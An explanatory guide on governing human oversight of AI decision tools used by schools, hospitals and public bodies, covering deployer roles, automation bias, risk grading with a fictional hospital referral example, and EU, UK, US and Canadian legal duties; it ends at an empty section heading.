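# How organisations that use AI can govern its oversight: assigning roles, second reviewers and appeals for the people affected

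## Who uses the system, who is affected, and what can go wrong

Schools, hospitals, insurers and public bodies use AI systems to mark essays, sort patients, score claims and flag people for investigation. Most of them buy these systems from someone else. Oversight is the work people do to find a system's errors and keep them from doing harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor a system and its output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. An organisation therefore has to assign the task, train people for it and give them time to do it, because having competent people near the system isn't enough. Governing oversight means deciding who does this work, when one person's check is enough, and how people affected by a decision can get it reconsidered.

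### Provider, deployer and affected person

The European Union's AI Act defines terms that are useful well outside the EU. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The legal definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, exclude personal, non-professional use. A school that runs its pupils' homework through an AI detector is therefore a deployer, but a parent who does the same at home is not.

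The deployer is the school or hospital, not the teacher or doctor at the screen. Yesiltuna (2026) compares versions of the Act and shows that "deployer" in the final text replaced "user" in earlier drafts. The newer term is less ambiguous, since the "user" of a hospital's software could be the hospital, a consultant or a patient.

One organisation can be both provider and deployer. A university that builds its own marking software and puts it into service under its own name holds both roles, and has no supplier to share the work with. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) has such organisations complete its questionnaire once for each role.

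An affected person is someone about whom the deployer uses the system's output, such as a student, patient or claimant. The Act's preamble acknowledges that use of a system may affect people other than the deployer (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13*). These people rarely chose the system and often do not know it exists.

Safety cannot be left to the provider alone, because some risks come from how an organisation uses a system, whatever its design. A provider can test the system on thousands of cases, publish its error rates and build a button that lets a reviewer override the output. But ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 93 Notification and information of persons by the deployer* reproduces the EU legislators' reasoning that the deployer, the organisation using the system, knows the context of use and the people likely to be affected, including vulnerable groups, and can therefore spot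 risks that nobody foresaw during development. Hospital staff, for example, might know that one local practice writes two-line referral letters, that the only specialist able to recognise a certain kind of mistake is away in August, and that many patients from one district do not answer post in English. Each of these facts affects whether a check or an appeal will work, and the provider cannot learn them from its test data.

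Some choices that look technical also belong to the deployer. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini gives the example of an algorithm that sets priorities on a health waiting list. An official used to weigh age, severity and other factors at the end of each case, looking at the person concerned. With the algorithm, someone sets the weights once, in advance, when configuring the software. If the public body leaves this to its supplier, a technician makes health policy, perhaps without realising it. Ferrari Zumbini sees the same problem when a town orders a bus-route optimiser without specifying whether short journeys, low cost or wide coverage should come first. The paper suggests that the authority give the supplier several scenarios, each weighting these aims differently, and then choose one itself.

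### Three ways an output becomes a decision

In the simplest arrangement the system decides alone, and its output takes effect without anyone considering the case first. This is sometimes harmless, as in Ferrari Zumbini's example of speeding fines from cameras, where the rule leaves nothing to weigh up. It is different when the output rests on a suspicion or a score. After complaints from 171 drivers in France, the Dutch data protection authority investigated how Uber had treated its drivers between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend an account on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first.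 In August 2026 the authority announced a fine of €825 million, the second largest ever under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026). Uber said that it would appeal.

In another arrangement, a person makes the decision using the system's output. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making under UK data protection law. A clocking-in system flags that an employee keeps arriving late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning.

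The remaining arrangement is sign-off, in which the system produces a result and a person confirms it. It causes the most trouble because it looks like a human decision. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate whom an automated process has given a low score. If the manager does this for every low score and never opens an application, each of those candidates gets the same answer they would have got without the manager. The click only adds a name to the record, so for those candidates the decision is in effect automated.

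A decision that a person signs off becomes automated in practice whenever that person lacks the time, information, authority or will to depart from the system's output. Even conscientious staff are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Gaube and colleagues write of an "illusion of human control", in which an organisation gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. An organisation that believes a person is deciding will also see no need for the safeguards it would attach to an openly automated decision.

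A decision has meaningful human involvement, and is more than a sign-off, when someone considers the case and can change the result. The ICO's March 2026 draft says this person should be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to alter it, should be trained to understand the system's limitations, and should take into account the data on which the output rests. This has to happen for every decision about a person, before the decision applies. Spot checks do not suffice, because no human has been involved in the cases that aren't picked. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system automatically decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and where a human looks at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. That decision lacks meaningful human involvement, so a deployer cannot turn an automated decision into a human one by adding an appeal route. The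 draft's wording may still change. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

In the recruitment example, a manager may well weigh the successful candidate's score and profile together, while the rejected candidate gets a less careful review, even though the software is the same for both. A deployer therefore has to ask separately how its staff reach each kind of outcome, especially refusals.

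It is hard to say how often organisations treat a person's sign-off as a decision when that person has not really made one. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, but there is little evidence beyond that.

### Two kinds of error in a hospital's referrals

Numbers make it easier to see the difficulties a reviewer faces. The hospital in this example and its figures are fictional, and every calculation from here on uses those figures.

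The hospital receives 20,000 referrals a year from family doctors. An AI tool reads each one and labels it urgent or routine, and the label determines how soon the patient gets an appointment. A panel of specialists with the full notes and plenty of time would judge 2,000 of the referrals urgent and the other 18,000 routine. The tool wrongly labels 200 of the urgent referrals as routine and 900 of the routine ones as urgent.

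| | Tool's label: urgent | Tool's label: routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Truly routine | 900 | 17,100 | 18,000 |
| Total | 2,700 | 17,300 | 20,000 |

The 200 are missed urgent referrals (false negatives). A patient who needs to be in clinic within days joins the ordinary queue instead, and may get worse while waiting. The 900 are false alarms (false positives). These patients see a specialist sooner than necessary, which does them no obvious harm. The harm falls on urgent patients, who have to compete with them for early appointments. False alarms make up a third of all the referrals labelled urgent (900 of 2,700).

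A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. The tool labels 18,900 of the 20,000 referrals correctly, an accuracy of 94.5%. A program that marked every referral routine would be 90% accurate, but it would miss all 2,000 urgent patients.

Reducing one kind of error also tends to increase the other. If the hospital has the tool mark a referral urgent on weaker evidence, it will generally miss fewer urgent patients but raise more false alarms. How much evidence to require depends on how many early appointments the hospital has and how dangerous a delay is, so the choice belongs to the deployer, as does the choice of weights for Ferrari Zumbini's waiting list. A false alarm can be more serious than a missed case. When a school uses software to detect cheating, for example, a false alarm means an honest student is accused, while a miss means one student gets away with cheating.

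The 200 missed referrals are among 17,300 labelled routine, or about one in every 87. A reviewer who made no mistakes would change those 200 labels and agree with the tool on the other 17,100, an agreement rate of 98.8%. A reviewer who clicked "confirm" all year without reading anything would have a rate of 100%, just over one percentage point higher, so the agreement rate barely distinguishes the two.

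In 2019, the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, since their decisions might count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The second condition matters more, because even a careful reviewer should be expected to agree often with a fairly good tool. Only some evidence of what the reviewer looked at can distinguish careful reviewers from those who approve outputs without assessing them.

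### What each safeguard can catch

A deployer can place three safeguards between an error and lasting harm, and they come in a fixed order.

The first reviewer checks the AI output before it takes effect and can change it. In principle this person can catch either kind of error, but only in the cases they are given. Suppose the hospital asks a consultant to confirm every urgent label because early appointments are scarce. The consultant then reads 2,700 referrals, a third of them false alarms, and may correct many of those errors. But the 200 urgent referrals that the tool missed are all labelled routine, so nobody checks them. To find any of them, someone must read referrals labelled routine, and there are more than six times as many of those.

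A second reviewer checks the same case before the decision takes effect and will catch some of the errors the first reviewer missed. How many depends on why the first reviewer missed them. If the first reviewer was tired, a second may well help. But if, for example, a family doctor's letter left out the one symptom that mattered, both reviewers will read the same letter and probably reach the same wrong conclusion. Adding a second person can also weaken the check, because each reviewer may rely on the other. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case and found that naming two overseers risked diffusing responsibility between them.

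An appeal usually begins after the decision has taken effect, when the affected person, or someone acting for them, challenges it. An appeal decider, who may be one person or a panel, then reconsiders it. Appeals are especially valuable because they can bring in facts that were never in the file, such as a symptom that the patient knows about but the letter left out.

Appeals catch only the errors that someone notices and challenges. A driver whose account stops working notices at once, but a patient whose urgent referral was missed receives a letter with a date some months away, just like the letter that 17,100 correctly labelled patients receive. To appeal, this patient would have to suspect that the date is wrong and know that they can contest it. Ferrari Zumbini makes the general point about public bodies that a right to challenge an algorithmic decision is effective only if people know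 they have received one and can get the information needed to contest it. Hardly any of the 900 patients with false alarms will ask for a later appointment. The system could therefore produce 1,100 wrong labels in a year without a single appeal.

In Austria, according to Ferrari Zumbini, a person facing an automated administrative decision can have the process suspended before it concludes and ask for a human assessment instead. They can therefore object before anything has gone wrong, but only if they know the process is under way.

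All three safeguards deal with one case at a time, and none fixes the tool. Suppose 40 of the 200 missed referrals come from the practice that writes two-line letters. A reviewer who corrects them one by one protects those 40 patients, but the tool will make the same mistakes next year. The hospital also needs what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which someone looks at results across many cases and has the system, or the way staff use it, changed. The fix might be as simple as asking the practice for longer letters, but the hospital will spot the pattern only if the reviewer's corrections reach someone whose job is to count them.

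## Sorting decisions by risk and finding the duties that apply

No organisation can check every output with equal care, so before a deployer appoints reviewers, it has to work out which decisions most need review and which ones must already be reviewed by law. It has to grade the risks itself as well as check the law, because a decision that looks minor to a school may carry legal duties, while a dangerous one may carry few until 2028.

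### Listing the decisions

The deployer should list decisions rather than systems, since one system often feeds several decisions. For each decision, it should record what the tool produces, who acts on it, what happens to the person affected under each possible result, and how many cases arise in a year. The list should also include decisions that staff make themselves after seeing the tool's output. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* likewise includes any system that makes or supports a decision at any point in the process, even when an officer has the final say.

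Each possible result gets its own line, so the hospital's referral tool needs at least two, one for referrals labelled urgent and one for those labelled routine.

Contracts don't reliably show what belongs on the list. A college might buy an AI tool to comment on practice essays. A year later, some teachers might be using its marks for coursework, and one department might be using them to decide who enters an advanced class. The contract would mention only the practice essays. Nobody but the teachers would know about the other two uses, so whoever compiles the list would have to ask them.

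### Grading each decision

Four factors determine how much review a decision needs. Severity is how badly an error could hurt the affected person. Reversibility is whether a later correction would put that person back where they should have been. Re-marking an essay can do this, but a patient who missed three months of treatment because of an error can't get that time back. Volume is the number of decisions made each year, which multiplied by the error rate gives the number of errors to expect. The last factor is whether the affected person is likely to notice an error and so be able to appeal.

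It is tempting to score each factor and add up the scores, but then a small caseload can cancel out a grave harm. A safer rule lets severity and reversibility set a starting level, which the other two factors can raise but never lower:

- Slight harm that a correction would put right starts at level 1.
- Serious harm that a correction would put right starts at level 2, as does slight harm that it would not.
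- Serious harm that no correction would fully put right starts at level 3.
- The level goes up by one if the affected person probably won't notice the error, or if there would be too many errors for staff to put right one at a time.

The level then sets the review.

| Level | Review |
|---|---|
| 1 | Staff check a sample afterwards and correct errors on request |
| 2 | A first reviewer checks the cases likeliest to be wrong, and a sample of the rest, before they take effect |
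| 3 | A first reviewer considers every case before it takes effect |
| 4 | As level 3, and the deployer either adds a second reviewer where that would catch more errors or stops using the output for this decision |

For the hospital and the college, the rule gives these results.

| Decision | Harm from an error | Would a correction put it right? | Would the person notice? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
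| Referral labelled urgent | Slight, and spread over other patients | Yes | No | 2 |
| Referral labelled routine | Serious | Not fully | No | 4 |
| Comments on a practice essay | Slight | Yes | Usually | 1 |
| Coursework mark | Serious | Yes, until results are final | Rarely | 3 |
| Mark that decides entry to the advanced class | Serious | Not once the class has started | Rarely | 4 |

The student with the wrong coursework mark sees the mark but can seldom tell whether a 58 should have been a 64. Sensible people will sometimes disagree about where "slight" ends and "serious" begins, because the thresholds are a matter of judgment. Writing down the reasons for a risk grade helps whoever revisits it understand why it was chosen.

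The hospital's grades show how easily an organisation can review the wrong decisions. If a consultant confirms only the urgent labels, all the checking goes to a level 2 decision and none to the level 4 one. At three minutes per letter, a specialist would need 135 hours a year to check the 2,700 urgent labels and 865 hours, about half a working year, to check the 17,300 routine ones. Even if the specialist found all 200 missed patients, finding each one would take more than four hours on average.

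The hospital might well think that worthwhile, but reading both piles takes 1,000 hours, as long as reading every letter without the tool. Any business case based on saving specialists' time would therefore fail.

The alternative is to use the output for a much less dangerous decision. Suppose the hospital uses the label only to set the order in which specialists read the letters. They read the 2,700 letters labelled urgent on the day they arrive and all the others within two working days, and they decide the priority themselves. An urgent patient whom the tool missed loses at most two working days instead of several months. The tool saves no reading time, but it gets most urgent patients seen sooner.

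Adding a reviewer should not lower a decision's risk grade. If it did, the deployer could grade a decision low-risk because someone reviews it, then conclude that it needs no reviewer.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government has used graded review for years. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire about each project. The score places the project at one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Carrying out those safeguards does not change the level, which can change only through a new assessment with updated information about the project.

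The directive describes the levels partly by how reversible their effects are. Effects at level I are typically brief and reversible, while those at level IV are irreversible and perpetual. A system may decide without a person's direct involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

Departments must also arrange peer review for projects at levels 2, 3 and 4, with at least one expert at levels 2 and 3, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the experts examine the system before it goes into use, and the department publishes their review or a plain-language summary. The experts never see an individual applicant's case, so an organisation borrowing the Canadian model would need to decide separately when a case needs a second reviewer.

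In its 2024 version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* told departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they did not know the answer to a question. A department that knew little about its system could therefore get a lower impact level, and so lighter safeguards, than one that had looked into it. Deployers should instead assume the highest-scoring answer until they know the correct one. The same guidance sensibly recommends that people from several disciplines complete the questionnaire together. In a hospital, that would mean at least a clinician, someone who books appointments and someone who understands the software.

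### Which systems the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties for deployers concern systems that the Act classes as "high-risk", whatever risk grade the deployer gives them. These systems fall into two groups. The first covers stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in eight areas that include education, employment and access to essential services. The second covers AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, and that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Many medical devices fall into this second group.

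Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including where the results steer a student's learning. The college's tool is therefore probably high-risk in law even for practice essays, which the college placed at level 1. The referral tool is harder to classify. Annex III mentions emergency triage and eligibility for public health services, but these referrals are not emergencies and the patients are already eligible. If the tool counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, it belongs to the product group. The hospital should ask the provider for its classification and reasons in writing.

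Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement, so a system can be high-risk even if a person confirms every result. An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm and only does something limited, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. The provider judges for itself whether this exemption applies, so a deployer has good reason to read the justification. The exemption never covers a system that profiles individuals. Kowalski expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

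A deployer can also become a provider by accident. Under Article 25, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This could happen if a college bought a tool that only corrected spelling and then used it to award marks. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation and technical access. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, exempts it from this duty if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system. This is another reason to list what staff actually do with a tool.

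### What a deployer must do under Articles 26 and 27

Article 26 sets out deployers' everyday duties. They must use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and sets no number of reviewers, minimum time per case or share of errors that reviewers must catch. The Commission has to issue guidelines on the article, which may fill some of these gaps. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match, but only for certain biometric identification systems.

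A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The hospital does not write family doctors' letters, but it can decide what a referral must contain before the tool processes it. It could meet this duty by, for example, refusing to run two-line letters through the tool.

Deployers must also monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Someone in the organisation therefore needs the power to switch the system off, even outside working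 hours or when doing so would disrupt booked appointments.

The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months may be too short for the hospital. A patient wrongly labelled routine might learn of the mistake only at an appointment eight months later, when the record of the tool's output could be gone. It makes sense to keep the logs for as long as someone can still challenge the decision.

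Deployers that use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about individuals must tell those individuals they are doing so. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Public authorities must also check the EU's database of high-risk systems, and must not use a system that should be listed there but isn't.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education and health care as examples of public services, so the duty may well cover a private school or clinic. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III, except those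 for critical infrastructure. A hospital would therefore not have to do this assessment for a tool that was high-risk only because it was a medical device.

According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what specific harms they face. It must also explain how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms. A college therefore needs to decide on its appeal route before it completes the form. The college must also send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when something changes.

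A deployer that has listed and graded its decisions will already have much of this material. The 2026 amendments also let it reuse relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that European privacy law may require for the same system.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Articles 26 and 27 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products.

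Article 4 already applies to every deployer, whatever the risk. It originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The change makes little difference to deployers of high-risk systems, because Article 26 will still require competent and trained overseers.

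The high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recital explaining this rule, a system counts as on the market from the sale of the first unit of that type and model. A private college could therefore license a marking tool in 2029 without Article 26 applying, because the provider first sold the same unchanged product in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030, when both providers and deployers must comply. A deployer should ask when its system first went on sale and what has changed since. Even if no duty applies yet, it would be unwise to skip oversight, since an old tool can make as many mistakes as a new one.

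The position of Article 86 is less clear. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, including the AI system's role in them. The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, so formally the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it.

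However, the right may have no practical effect for now. It covers only decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. When the Commission presented its proposal to national governments, its slides stated that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025).

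That answer was about the proposal. Neither the final Article 113 nor the recital explaining it mentions Article 86. A claimant could argue that Annex III, which Article 86 refers to directly, is already in force. The Commission's reading seems stronger, because Annex III defines its systems by reference to Article 6. But the text does not settle the point, so a cautious deployer would prepare to give explanations before December 2027.

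### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has prohibited decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. This applies whether or not the system is high-risk. The National Law Review summarises the exceptions as consent and certain other conditions, such as necessity for a contract. Legislation can also authorise such decisions. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

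Much therefore depends on the word "solely". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the word in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused the claimant, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

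The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The judges worried that if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, an agency could produce the score that effectively settled the matter and still avoid Article 22.

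An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a person at the end of the process. However, the judgment dealt with a score that one organisation passed to another, so applying its reasoning to a hospital whose own staff confirm a tool's labels is an inference, though a fairly natural one. The court also gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

A high agreement rate can't be the only test either, because even a perfect reviewer of the hospital's routine labels would agree with the tool in "almost all cases". A deployer that buys scores from a provider should agree with that provider on who will answer a person's request for human intervention, because the provider may have its own duties after the SCHUFA ruling.

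Under Article 22, an EU deployer cannot leave a decision with significant effects at level 1 or 2 of the grading procedure, where nobody considers most cases in advance, unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a separate reform of data protection law. A draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Parliament was still considering the reform in August 2026, according to Kowalski, and further negotiations were likely. Deployers should follow the existing article until the EU changes it.

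### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK had the same Article 22 but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. When judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the definition could change without a new Act of Parliament.

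The rules remain stricter for sensitive data, including health data. Article 22B allows a solely automated decision based on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or the law makes the decision necessary and there is also a substantial public interest.

The change therefore matters much more to the college than to the hospital. A UK college could let the tool's mark decide entry to the advanced class without a teacher reading the essay, if it gave students the four safeguards. A UK hospital whose tool reads medical letters would still need to meet the stricter conditions or have someone consider each case.

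The college's decision is still at level 4. The safeguards help students who suspect that their mark is wrong, but few students will, which is partly why the risk level is high. UK law may permit a college to leave out the first reviewer even when its own risk grading shows that it needs one.

### Federal agencies and Colorado in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, but the White House budget office sets rules for federal agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, concerns "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, trained operators and human oversight. Agencies must also offer affected people timely human review and a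 chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the system or get a waiver from its chief AI officer.

The memorandum does not bind private companies or state governments. Colorado tried to fill part of that gap with a broad AI law in 2024, but repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

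Colorado's new law drops the annual impact assessments that the old one would have required, so the state has no equivalent of Article 27 of the EU AI Act. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

Several duties in Colorado's AI law depend on what counts as an "adverse outcome". Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) defines this as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them materially worse terms, such as a higher price. Worse terms are easy to overlook when listing decisions. For example, an insurer that accepts every applicant but uses a score to charge some of them much more is still making adverse decisions.

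The law will apply to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, but that date isn't certain. Skadden says it depends on the attorney general completing the necessary rules in time, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. A deployer with customers in Colorado should check the status of the rules and the challenge before relying on the date.

### Duties and dates

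| Duty | Who is bound | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (AI Act, Article 4) | All deployers and providers | Since February 2025; softened July 2026 |
| Oversight, monitoring, suspension and logs (AI Act, Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (in regulated products) |
| Telling people about the system's use in decisions (AI Act, Article 26) | Deployers of Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
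| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain credit and insurance users | 2 December 2027 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems with unchanged designs | Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Explanation of decisions (AI Act, Article 86) | Deployers of Annex III systems | Formally 2 August 2026; probably no effect before 2 December 2027 |
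| Limits on solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Organisations under EU data protection law | Since May 2018 |
| Safeguards for solely automated decisions (UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D) | Organisations under UK data protection law | Since 5 February 2026 |
| Minimum practices for high-impact AI (M-25-21) | US federal agencies | April 2026 |
| Notice, records and human review (Colorado SB 26-189) | Organisations using automated tools in consequential decisions about consumers | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |
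| Safeguards by impact level (Canadian directive) | Canadian federal departments | Since April 2020 |

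## Assigning oversight roles

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support, but leaves deployers to work out how much of each is enough, and many never do. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* draws on assessments of about a dozen organisations and finds that teams point to an organisation chart and assume it proves they have oversight. Sharma would rather see a named reviewer, a note of what that person may decide and when they should step in, a route for raising problems, and a record of what happened. To produce that evidence, a deployer has to turn each of the four requirements into a test that someone could fail.

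### Testing competence, training, authority and support

A competent reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends keeping an up-to-date list of the skills each role needs, and periodically testing reviewers without the system's help. Such a test is much better evidence of competence than a job title. The hospital could give a specialist thirty old referral letters without their labels, and compare the specialist's answers with what later happened to the patients. A booking clerk who confirms clinical priorities would fail, and so might a heart specialist who reads letters about skin complaints.

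Reviewers need training on the particular system they oversee and the ways it goes wrong. Practice on the system's known errors is better evidence of this training than an attendance sheet. The practice should have taken place since the system's last update because, as EDPS points out, an update can make earlier training obsolete. A trained specialist at the hospital would know, for example, that the tool does badly on two-line letters. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how police and judges in the Basque Country use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. They reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, did not know how to fit them into their decisions, and in some instances followed them uncritically.

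A reviewer has authority if they can change the result themselves. The job description should state this, and the records should contain overrides that took effect without anyone else's permission. If a manager has to approve each override, the reviewer can only request a change. It then takes a form and a conversation to disagree with the tool but only one click to agree, so a busy reviewer will probably let doubtful cases through. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), whoever oversees a decision should have both the authority and the competence to change it. An approval rule separates the two by giving the authority to a manager who may not have read the case.

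Overseers can also lose their authority without any written rule. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls powers that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options". It also warns that someone who has to file a report after an override may let a wrong output stand because they can't think of a good enough explanation. The hospital needs reasons because it learns from them, but it could ask for a brief one whether the specialist agrees or disagrees with the tool, so that neither answer is less work.

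Support means time, information and managers who back the reviewer. The hospital's 20,000 letters take 1,000 hours a year to read, or about four hours each working day. If the rota allows only two hours, the specialists lack support, however good they are. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) did not give its staff this support. It compared tax records with the income welfare claimants had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices and, according to EDPS, had the understanding and the theoretical power to override them. But their targets rewarded the number of notices over accuracy, and many staff processed them without proper review.

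Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call this kind of arrangement "fictional human oversight" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. The law may do little to prevent it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. That context includes the rotas and targets that the deployer sets.

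### What the four words leave out

A reviewer could pass all four tests and still not want to find errors. Sterz and colleagues cover this gap. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can change the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: they can decide what to do and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
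- Fitting intentions: they actually want to reduce the risk.

Authority roughly corresponds to causal power, competence and training mostly serve epistemic access, and support helps with self-control. None of these legal terms clearly covers intentions. Sterz and colleagues reached their conditions by argument, not experiment, and they accept that oversight can be more or less effective. The conditions are still useful because strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another, so even an excellent specialist protects nobody if they can't change a label.

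There is also some experimental evidence that intentions matter. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions, some of them with AI recommendations. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. A deployer should therefore ask what each reviewer gains or loses by overriding the system. A claims handler who earns a bonus for closing files quickly has a reason to agree with the software, regardless of training.

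### The six roles

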